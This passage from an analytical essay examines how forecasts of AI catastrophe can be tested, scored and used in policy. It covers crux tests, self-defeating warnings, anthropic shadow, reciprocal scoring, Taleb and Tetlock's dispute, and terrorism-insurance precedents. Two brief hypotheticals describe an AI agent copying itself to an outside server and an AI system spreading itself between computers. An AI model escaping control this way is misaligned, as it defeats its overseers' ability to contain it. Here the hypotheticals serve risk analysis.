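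The virology test offers a less favourable comparison. Experts in the earlier study put the chance of an outbreak at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. After AI did so, the later group's first forecast for the same year was only 0.3%, even though it used a broader definition of an outbreak that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The groups had different members, and some in the second may not have known about the result. The result may also have seemed less alarming because it came without the wider progress that the first group had imagined. Asking the original 46 experts again would help to separate these explanations.

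Other news can also change people's minds between two surveys. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by comparing a prediction market's average price in the 24 hours before a crux resolves with its average in the 24 hours after. It had eight AI models propose cruxes for 293 market questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model's cruxes scored 0.016 bits, a measure of how far the price moved, against 0.007 for moments chosen at random. For a market at 50%, those scores are equivalent to moving to about 57.5% and about 55%, respectively.

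AI forecasters should be easier to test than people, because a tester can give the same model a question with and without the news that a condition has been met. Reber and colleagues compared the cruxes that models named in advance with the points on which the models' repeated forecasts differed, and their results suggest that asking models what would change their minds is not enough. In the two examples they show, a basketball game and an airline's possible bankruptcy, the two lists overlapped far less than they would have if the same cruxes had been assigned to them at random.

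## Catastrophes that are prevented, disputed or never scored

Some doubts about forecasts of AI catastrophe would remain even if testers could ask forecasters unlimited questions. A warning may lead people to prevent the event, and nobody can score a forecast of human extinction after it comes true. After a smaller disaster, people may disagree about whether AI caused it.

### Warnings that prevent the event

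Suppose a forecaster warns that a new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a year. The developer responds by restricting access, which cuts the risk to 0.5%, and the year passes quietly. This outcome gives no reason to think better or worse of the forecaster, even if critics call the warning a false alarm. A quiet year was 99.5% likely once access was restricted, and it would have been just as likely if the risk had been 0.5% all along.

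A longer record doesn't help distinguish a good forecaster from an alarmist when precautions prevent most of the disasters the good forecaster warns about. Suppose the good forecaster correctly gives each of 200 independent systems a 5% risk of disaster, and precautions then cut each risk to 0.5%. The alarmist also says 5% for 200 systems, but their risk was only 0.5% to begin with. Each forecaster will see one disaster on average instead of ten, so both will seem to have exaggerated the danger tenfold.

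Sometimes no single number can be right, because publishing a forecast changes the risk. Suppose the developer acts only if the published risk is at least 1%. Publishing 5% then lowers the risk to 0.5%, while publishing 0.5% leaves it at 5%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate risk for each response, for example 5% if the developer changes nothing and 0.5% if it restricts access. A tester can then look separately at the warnings that developers ignored. The table shows the expected number of disasters if developers act on half of the 200 warnings.

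| | 100 warnings followed by action | 100 ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 0.5 | 5 |
| Alarmist | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Disaster would follow three or more of the ignored warnings 88% of the time for the good forecaster and 1.4% of the time for the alarmist. As with other conditional forecasts, the comparison is fair only if developers' reasons for ignoring a warning are unrelated to the true risk.

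The headline forecasts from AIRO and the LEAP panel are unconditional, so they should already allow for whatever prevention the forecasters expect. AIRO's forecast of 0.47% by 2030 could mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will probably contain it.

Forecasts can also help make themselves come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the prediction of steady improvement in computer chips. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to fall behind if they did not keep up with the predicted pace. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress may likewise attract money and talent that speed it up. A low forecast of catastrophe, however, could raise the risk if it persuades people to skip precautions.

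### Why extinction never appears in the historical record

People can only study a past that they or their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore lead us to underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped out humanity. Let *P* be the probability of a disaster in some period and *Q* the probability that humanity survives it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with a disaster in their past is

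*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive in only five of those 50. That leaves 55 inhabited worlds, and people in five of them, or 9%, find an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival, *Q*, approaches zero, and they conclude that history can't give us any confidence about events that nobody would survive.

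*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes a popular version of the anthropic shadow argument that says surviving the Cold War is not evidence of anything, because even if nuclear war had destroyed humanity in 99% of possible worlds, everyone born later would live in a world where it hadn't.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning uses only part of the evidence, because long survival is a sign that deadly events are rare, and this exactly offsets the bias. Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods with one eruption, and the chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%. We want to compare eruption rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11 per period.

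| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 |
| Only one eruption happened, given that humanity survived | 1 in 2 | 3.9 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 |

Ćirković and colleagues emphasize the effect in the second row. The combined result, 281 / 3.9 = 72, is the same as we would get by counting one eruption in 11 periods, as if eruptions were coin tosses. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history but was never in danger from its volcanoes. The Martian and a person on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have survived to observe a fatal eruption.

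*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds the same cancellation for an imaginary catastrophe that changes the colour of the sky instead of killing everyone. On this view, surviving the Cold War does count as evidence. Someone who initially thought a 99% and a 10% chance of extinction were equally plausible should now consider the 10% figure 90 times as likely as the 99% figure.

The dispute isn't entirely settled, because Thomas expects some philosophers to reject the premise that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist. But the objection to the anthropic shadow seems stronger than the argument for it, because defenders of the shadow have to explain why two people with the same evidence about volcanoes should disagree about them.

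Correcting for the shadow can also discard useful evidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* estimates how often cosmic events sterilize whole regions of space. It uses the date of Earth's formation to avoid relying on our own survival, and concludes with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas treats the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as ordinary evidence and gets a minimum of 4.5 billion years, in line with the rule of three.

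The dispute matters less for AI, because there is so little history to interpret. Thomas calculates that humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk were 1 in 100 million a year than if it were 1 in 14,000. But those figures come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, which excludes risks that people create. Powerful AI is so new that its years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, even if each one counts fully.

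Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the bias barely affects most smaller catastrophes. By their formula, the true probability is at most 1/*Q* times the observed one, where *Q* is the chance that humanity survives the event. An AI catastrophe as defined here could leave up to 90% of people alive. If humanity survived nine out of ten such events, the true rate would be at most 11% higher than the observed rate. For a disaster that kills thousands, the correction is practically zero. Ćirković and colleagues also expect less bias when we can study a hazard elsewhere, as astronomers do when they count exploding stars in other galaxies, but we have no other planet with AI to observe.

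### Near misses

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* imagines one civilization that deflects incoming asteroids and another that does nothing. The second considers its strategy a success for as long as it exists. The first is safer, and it also knows how many asteroids would have hit it. Analysts hope to learn about other catastrophes in the same way, using

rate of catastrophe = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

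Near misses can be counted, but the chance that one becomes a catastrophe is hard to estimate if none has yet done so. Suppose there have been 20 near misses in ten years and no catastrophes. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is below 15%, with 95% confidence. At two near misses a year, the rate of catastrophe is then below 0.3 a year. But the rule gives the same limit from ten years without a catastrophe, with no data on near misses.

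Near misses are useful when investigators can work out how close each one came to catastrophe. They can find out which safeguards failed, which one worked and how often that one fails in tests. Part of the risk estimate can then rest on events that are common enough to measure, although the analyst still has to assume that the remaining safeguards fail independently.

Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the only natural disaster that nearly ended humanity. It may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Their general model first assumes that every level of deadliness is equally likely. If humanity has survived *k* disasters of one kind, the chance that the next one is fatal is then 1/(*k* + 2), which is a third after one disaster and a twelfth after ten. With Toba as the only case, the estimate depends mostly on the starting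 assumption.

People may disagree about what counts as a near miss. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy within an hour. One analyst may see the beginning of an escape, while another sees proof that monitoring works. If developers get better at detecting such events, the number of reported near misses could rise while the danger falls. Some routes to catastrophe may not produce near misses.

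### No reward after extinction

Proper scoring rules are supposed to make honesty the best strategy, but this assumes that forecasters receive their scores. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a probability of *q* and reports *p*. If extinction happens, nobody is left to give or receive a score, so the expected Brier penalty is

(1 − *q*) × *p*².

This is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Betting markets have the same problem, because a contract that pays $1 after extinction is worthless to its owner.

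A catastrophe with survivors weakens the incentive without removing it. Let *s* be the chance that the forecaster will still be alive and the scoring system still working afterwards. The report with the best expected score is then

*p* = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% and that *s* is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting 2.6%. For small risks, the best report is roughly the forecaster's actual belief multiplied by *s*. A tester who knew *s* could correct for this, but it is hard to guess how well any institution would work after a tenth of humanity had died.

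Other incentives push forecasts up. Ebert and Milne quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who observed that people see a missed disaster as worse than a false alarm, so forecasters tend to predict too many severe events. Sergeant Finley, for example, predicted 100 tornadoes in a period that had 51. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing tornado forecasts with outcomes, but they can't do the same for forecasts of extinction.

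Many forecasters want to be right, and colleagues can criticize their reasoning today. Both give forecasters a reason to be careful, but neither can show whether their forecasts are accurate.

### Disputed causes and wrong answers

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

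Two judges could disagree about whether AI was the proximate cause of Herzberg's death, even though the accident involved a single car and investigators had detailed records of it. One could say it was, because the software failed at its main task, while the other could disagree because the official investigation put a person's failure first.

People may disagree about whether AI caused a catastrophe. Someone might use an AI model to design a pathogen, or automated weapons might escalate a war that people had started. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays some part, and a strict judge would blame AI in only one in five such cases. The correct forecast is then 0.5% under a broad definition and 0.1% under a strict one, so two forecasters could differ by a factor of five without disagreeing about what will happen. Question writers can reduce this ambiguity by naming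 the judges in advance and by asking separately whether the event would have happened without AI and whether a person intended it.

Simple mistakes in recording outcomes are also a serious problem when testing forecasts of small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 0.1% to each of 3,000 independent questions, and a tester rejects the forecasts if the record shows seven or more events.

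| Share of "no" outcomes wrongly recorded as "yes" | Expected events in the record | Chance of rejecting the correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 39% |
| 1% | 33 | Almost 100% |

Even if the record is right 99.9% of the time, the test is too unreliable to use. Bosse and colleagues had 100 automatic answers checked, and one was a false "yes". That result is compatible with a true rate of false "yes" answers anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks with no false "yes", or 6,500 hours of work at their checker's pace.

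Careful human question writers also have to cancel some questions. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions, while Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of theirs need to be. One of their questions had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. A catastrophe could interrupt record-keeping much more severely.

### Records from earlier AI systems

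Thomas's argument that past frequencies are a good guide assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. That assumption is reasonable for volcanoes but not for AI, whose capabilities can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam in 2020, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Even a perfect record of harms from systems that only answer questions may be a poor guide to systems that act on their own for days.

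If each generation of AI produces 300 resolved questions, and every question loses half its value as evidence when a new generation arrives, the record is worth 300 + 150 + 75 + … questions. This total never exceeds 600, however many generations pass. At a stated probability of 0.1%, 600 questions give 0.6 expected events, which is enough to detect a tenfold understatement but not a threefold one.

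A tester can partly address this by checking forecasts made before a new generation appeared and resolved afterwards. Good results would show that the forecaster can anticipate change. But the same surprise affects every question that spans a given transition, so ten transitions may give little more than ten independent observations. The older record isn't encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. It could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

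### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some methods compare forecasters with each other instead of waiting for outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong track records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer.

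The method can pay forecasters immediately, so their reward doesn't depend on surviving a catastrophe. It can also score a warning's forecasts of what would happen with and without a response, even though only one of those outcomes can be observed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen forecasters to estimate US deaths with and without various policies, assuming each policy started immediately. The forecasters converged on which policies they thought would work best.

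To test accuracy, they also ran an experiment in which 1,284 online participants answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which resolved less than four weeks later. Some participants could win a prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, others for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. The table shows the median errors, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers are better.

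| Basis for the prize | Error in the best guess | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring made people's best guesses about as accurate as scoring by outcomes did (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse over the whole range of their estimates, including the 5th and 95th percentiles (p = 0.03). The experiment didn't test anything as rare as a 0.1% event.

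It also used a target panel that was good at such questions. The 17 superforecasters' best guesses had a median error of −0.87, better than any other group's. Nobody knows which group should be the target panel for questions about AI catastrophe.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward lazy answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all find 100 million in a quick search, or all do careful modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Only the careful answer is stable if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number and knows that at least one person will work hard.

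That second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project still disagreed widely after discussion. The concerned group's forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the groups had scored each other, each would have done best by reporting the other's forecast, so good scores would have shown only that they knew each other's opinions.

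Forecasters may also leave out something they know if they think the other group doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. One part of the score rewards good predictions. The other part rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

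score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / predicted share).

Suppose 30% of experts say that the risk of AI catastrophe is above 1%, but they typically predicted that 20% would. Those who said "above 1%" score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and the others score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that belief to be more common than a sceptic would, and so more common than the group predicts. In a large group with similar background assumptions, honesty is then the best strategy if everyone else is honest.

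Karger and colleagues cite a study in which this method made answers to online surveys more honest. The method could help if experts hide their real views to avoid embarrassment. But someone who is honestly mistaken can score just as well as someone who is right.

Agreement among forecasters can be a useful sign of skill on ordinary questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes about 100 resolved questions to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and suggests that comparing people's forecasts with one another could identify the skilled ones sooner. Researchers can check this method against later outcomes on ordinary questions, but not on AI catastrophe, where all the forecasters may share an error.

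The theoretical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* assumes that each forecaster receives an independent and unbiased clue about the truth. Suppose instead that all the clues contain the same error *b*, as well as individual errors with variance *σ*². The average of *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Recruiting more forecasters reduces the second term, and so do larger prizes if they lead people to do more research. But neither changes *b*, and comparing forecasters with each other can't reveal it. If the true risk is 5% and everyone says 0.5% because they trust the same flawed argument, they all get perfect reciprocal scores. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to such errors. AI forecasters may be even more vulnerable, since copies of the same model could predict each other almost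 perfectly while all being wrong.

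## Whether policy should use forecasts that cannot be validated

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can check forecasts of catastrophe against outcomes. Some critics say governments should ignore these forecasts. Defenders reply that every policy, including doing nothing, depends on a guess about the risk, and that people can at least examine a written guess. The dispute matters less for measures that are worth taking at almost any plausible probability of catastrophe than for measures whose value depends on that probability.

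### The case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the critics' argument in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts privately, but they do object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so forecasters have to justify their probabilities with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a track record.

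Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar events. For car accidents, choosing a different data set might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Calling the forecast a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that forecasters still have to decide what kind of event they are forecasting, and that each description leads to a different estimate.

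A good theory can make up for missing history. No asteroid impact has ended a civilization in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it, and no one has a comparable model of either.

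Narayanan and Kapoor describe probabilities that rest only on a forecaster's judgement as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They doubt that we can tell from a track record whose judgement to trust, because skill at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented events, and because overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states the true probability, and the other does the same but states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

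These numbers are so large mainly because the comparison includes every question, and luck on ordinary questions hides the difference. A tester could look only at the questions to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Those events would happen 0.5% of the time on average, and detecting that twofold overstatement takes about 1,900 such questions. Only one question in 100 is that unlikely, so the full record would need about 190,000 questions. The conclusion still holds, because no forecaster of AI catastrophe has a record close to that long. But the obstacle is the shortage of relevant outcomes rather than the scoring rule.

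Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their effect on the forecasts. They also argue that the logarithmic score penalizes low forecasts so severely that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk has an incentive to report the higher end of the range. This argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the best report is the average. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range but is also the correct figure for calculating expected losses.

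They advise forecasting milestones instead, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, where forecasters can build a track record. In their view, governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence and reject restrictions on AI development.

### The case for stating a probability

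The last part of that advice also relies on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the same unprecedented event. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

A Metaculus staff member, writing in a personal capacity, replied to the essay that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, so numbers make disagreements easier to see. One of the essay's examples supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. This bewildered experts, who might not have noticed that they disagreed with her if she hadn't given a number.

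Numbers also let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. The Metaculus reply gives the example of a hypothetical sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk alone amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" each time, nobody could have found the mistake.

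Forecasts can also draw attention to early signs of danger. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. A similar rise in a forecast of AI catastrophe would show that forecasters had become more worried, but we would have much less reason to think they were right.

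Without explicit forecasts, policy often rests on judgements that nobody records. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that policy decisions already depend on beliefs about one-off events, such as whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement. If officials write these beliefs down as probabilities, researchers can study their errors. For example, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studies overconfidence using more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Being able to study errors is a good reason to record forecasts, but not a reason to trust a particular one.

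The Forecasting Research Institute's case for its work on AI risk is similar. According to *About FRI*, the institute aims to improve decisions on high-stakes issues, partly by using conditional forecasts to identify promising policies. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, has acknowledged difficulties such as slow feedback on accuracy. With Karger and Atanasov, he presents them as a reason to design better tournaments and questions rather than to stop forecasting.

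### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who studies extreme events, has a different objection, which is that a probability may be the wrong thing to forecast even if it is accurate. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), a trader expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. This can be sensible if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because it then falls by 2.3% on average.

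The gap between the probability of a loss and its expected size can be much larger for wars and pandemics. If losses follow a power law with exponent *α*, the average loss among those above a threshold *K* is

*K* × *α* / (*α* − 1).

If the harm from events above some threshold follows a power law, the average harm depends on the exponent. The average is 1.5 times the threshold with an exponent of 3, 11 times with an exponent of 1.1, and infinite at 1 or below. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) put the exponent for pandemic deaths below 1. They called it a "masquerade" to assess such risks with forecasting tournaments instead of extreme-value theory.

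Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant for that purpose. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organizers chose events with probabilities between about 10% and 90%. Better forecasters can help decision-makers catch real dangers with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based loosely on tournament results, when both groups catch half of the real dangers, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they will accept.

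Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare events must be before the methods stop helping. But Tetlock and colleagues argue that Taleb's side needs probabilities too, because society can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster and has to decide which ones are likely enough to justify spending money on.

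Taleb, Richman and colleagues emphasized in their reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), that a danger can grow while the probability of a yes-or-no event falls. Suppose the chance of an accident with at least 1,000 deaths falls from 2% to 1%, but the typical toll rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The expected number of deaths then rises from 20 to 1,000. Taleb and his colleagues also asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

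Taleb and Tetlock wrote in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that yes-or-no forecasts capture most real-world exposures poorly. Tetlock now reads the paper as an attempt to combine the two approaches, while Taleb reads it as showing that they don't complement each other when losses are fat-tailed.

Taleb's objection is weaker for AI catastrophe than for most disasters. By definition, an AI catastrophe must kill at least a tenth of humanity, so the toll can be at most ten times the threshold. Even with an exponent of 1, the average toll would be about 3.3 times the threshold if we count any value above the world population as the death of everyone. For an event defined by at least 50 deaths, the same calculation gives about 20 times the threshold, and most of that average comes from very rare, enormous events. However, the upper limit does not apply for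 people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### How precise a forecast has to be

A probability affects a decision only if it could change which option is best. Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the expected loss from an event that would cost *L*. If the event has probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × *f* × *L* on average. It is therefore worth its cost when *p* is above the break-even probability,

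*C* / (*fL*).

AIRO's harm thresholds value a death at $2.2 million, so 800 million deaths would count as about $1,760 trillion. The table applies the formula to two forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and to two hypothetical measures that would each remove 1% of the expected loss by 2030.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worthwhile at 0.1%? | Worthwhile at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
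| $10 billion | 0.057% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 0.57% | No | Yes |

A government needs to know which forecast is right to decide on the more expensive measure, but not to decide on the cheaper one. AIRO's actual forecast for 2030, 0.47%, and the expert panel's 0.3% would lead to the same decision on each measure, so the government could act without knowing which of those two is better. Finding that out would take about 8,000 worlds.

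The break-even probability also helps determine how long a track record a decision needs. The cheaper measure stops being worthwhile only if a 1% forecast is about 18 times too high, and about 300 independent questions forecast at 1% could reveal an overstatement that large. The more expensive measure stops being worthwhile if the forecast is just 1.8 times too high, and detecting that would take more than 1,900 such questions. Either way, the questions would have to be similar enough to AI catastrophe for the forecaster's accuracy to carry over.

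The same reasoning answers Taleb's question about the South China Sea. A shipping company that could pay $16 million to avoid a $100 million loss should do so at a probability of 17% but not at 15%. If avoiding the loss cost only $5 million, the company should pay in both cases. Tetlock and colleagues ask about a larger change: what would a prudent US president have done in autumn 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%?

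The other inputs can matter as much as the probability. If the $10 billion measure removed 0.1% of the loss instead of 1%, its break-even probability would be ten times as high. The size of the loss can be just as uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of human-caused epidemics, safeguards reduced the median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 from 1.25% to 0.4%. At AIRO's value, 100,000 deaths count as $220 billion, so the safeguards would be worth up to $1.9 billion for that year. But the question covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If the average one killed 2 million people, the safeguards would be worth $37 billion, and assuming only 100,000 deaths would distort the result as much as a twentyfold error in the probability.

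If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, the break-even probability is zero and no precaution is too extreme. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. They add that even if the loss is finite, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development. Whether it does also depends on how much stopping would reduce the risk and what people would lose as a result.

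### Using a range of probabilities

A government that trusts no single forecast can use a range instead. Suppose it considers every probability between 0.1% and 1% reasonable. The $10 billion measure is worthwhile throughout that range, so the government should adopt it. The $100 billion measure is worthwhile only in its upper part, so the government needs another rule to decide, such as acting on the highest probability it considers reasonable.

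*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report risks as ranges or as a grid of likelihood and severity. It also requires them to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a developer that accepts risks of up to 0.1% and uses a tenfold margin would need an estimate below 0.01%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' own thresholds often lack this margin.

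The main objection to ranges is that someone has to choose their endpoints. A range for AI catastrophe that runs from one in a million to 10% will not settle most expensive decisions. If the government acts on the highest figure, the most pessimistic forecaster it takes seriously will in effect decide the policy. Excluding that forecaster requires a judgement about who is credible, and there is no adequate track record on which to base it.

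Narayanan and Kapoor's rule avoids this choice by requiring a policy to be beneficial even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against cyberattacks could qualify, because it also prevents ordinary crime. But the rule would reject the $10 billion measure if its only benefit was preventing catastrophe, even though the measure would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.057%. One reader of the essay asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

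Cosmos Institute suggests other ways to act without a headline probability. Governments can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harms that would trigger stronger action. This works well for problems that grow gradually, but offers less protection if a catastrophe has a different cause from the smaller harms before it.

### Precautionary rules

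A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. For threats to survival that can spread through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" rather than evidence of harm. They argue that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before the plane leaves. Waiting for evidence of harm is especially dangerous when only the disaster itself would provide it.

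The rule covers only risks that multiply, as an infection does when each patient infects several others, so that frivolous warnings don't trigger it. An engineered pathogen would clearly qualify, and so might an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer. A faulty medical chatbot probably would not.

Tetlock and colleagues object that a strong version of this rule gives a veto to anyone who can tell a frightening enough story. People have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A defender of precaution can dismiss these stories only by judging them too improbable, and so still relies on a probability. Limiting the rule to risks that multiply reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an implausible story can also describe a risk that multiplies.

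The rule is unclear when both options carry a risk of catastrophe. If restricting AI in one country could give the lead to a more reckless developer elsewhere, nobody can provide evidence that either choice is harmless. A government then has to compare the two risks, even if only roughly.

### Terrorism insurance as a precedent

Insurers faced a similar lack of history after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. As Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, certain insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism and pay the first part of any losses. Above a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest, and sometimes recovers the money later through surcharges on premiums. Insurers still have to guess how likely an attack is when they set prices, but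 the government limits how much they can lose if they guess wrong.

The US Treasury also sends insurers a detailed scenario and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

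Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. Nobody would need to know the probability of a catastrophe, because the Treasury asks only how large the losses would be if a scenario happened. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. If a precaution costing $100 million reduced a $240 billion loss by 10%, or $24 billion, its break-even probability would be about 0.4%. Officials could then judge whether the risk is above or below 0.4%, which is easier than agreeing on a precise figure.

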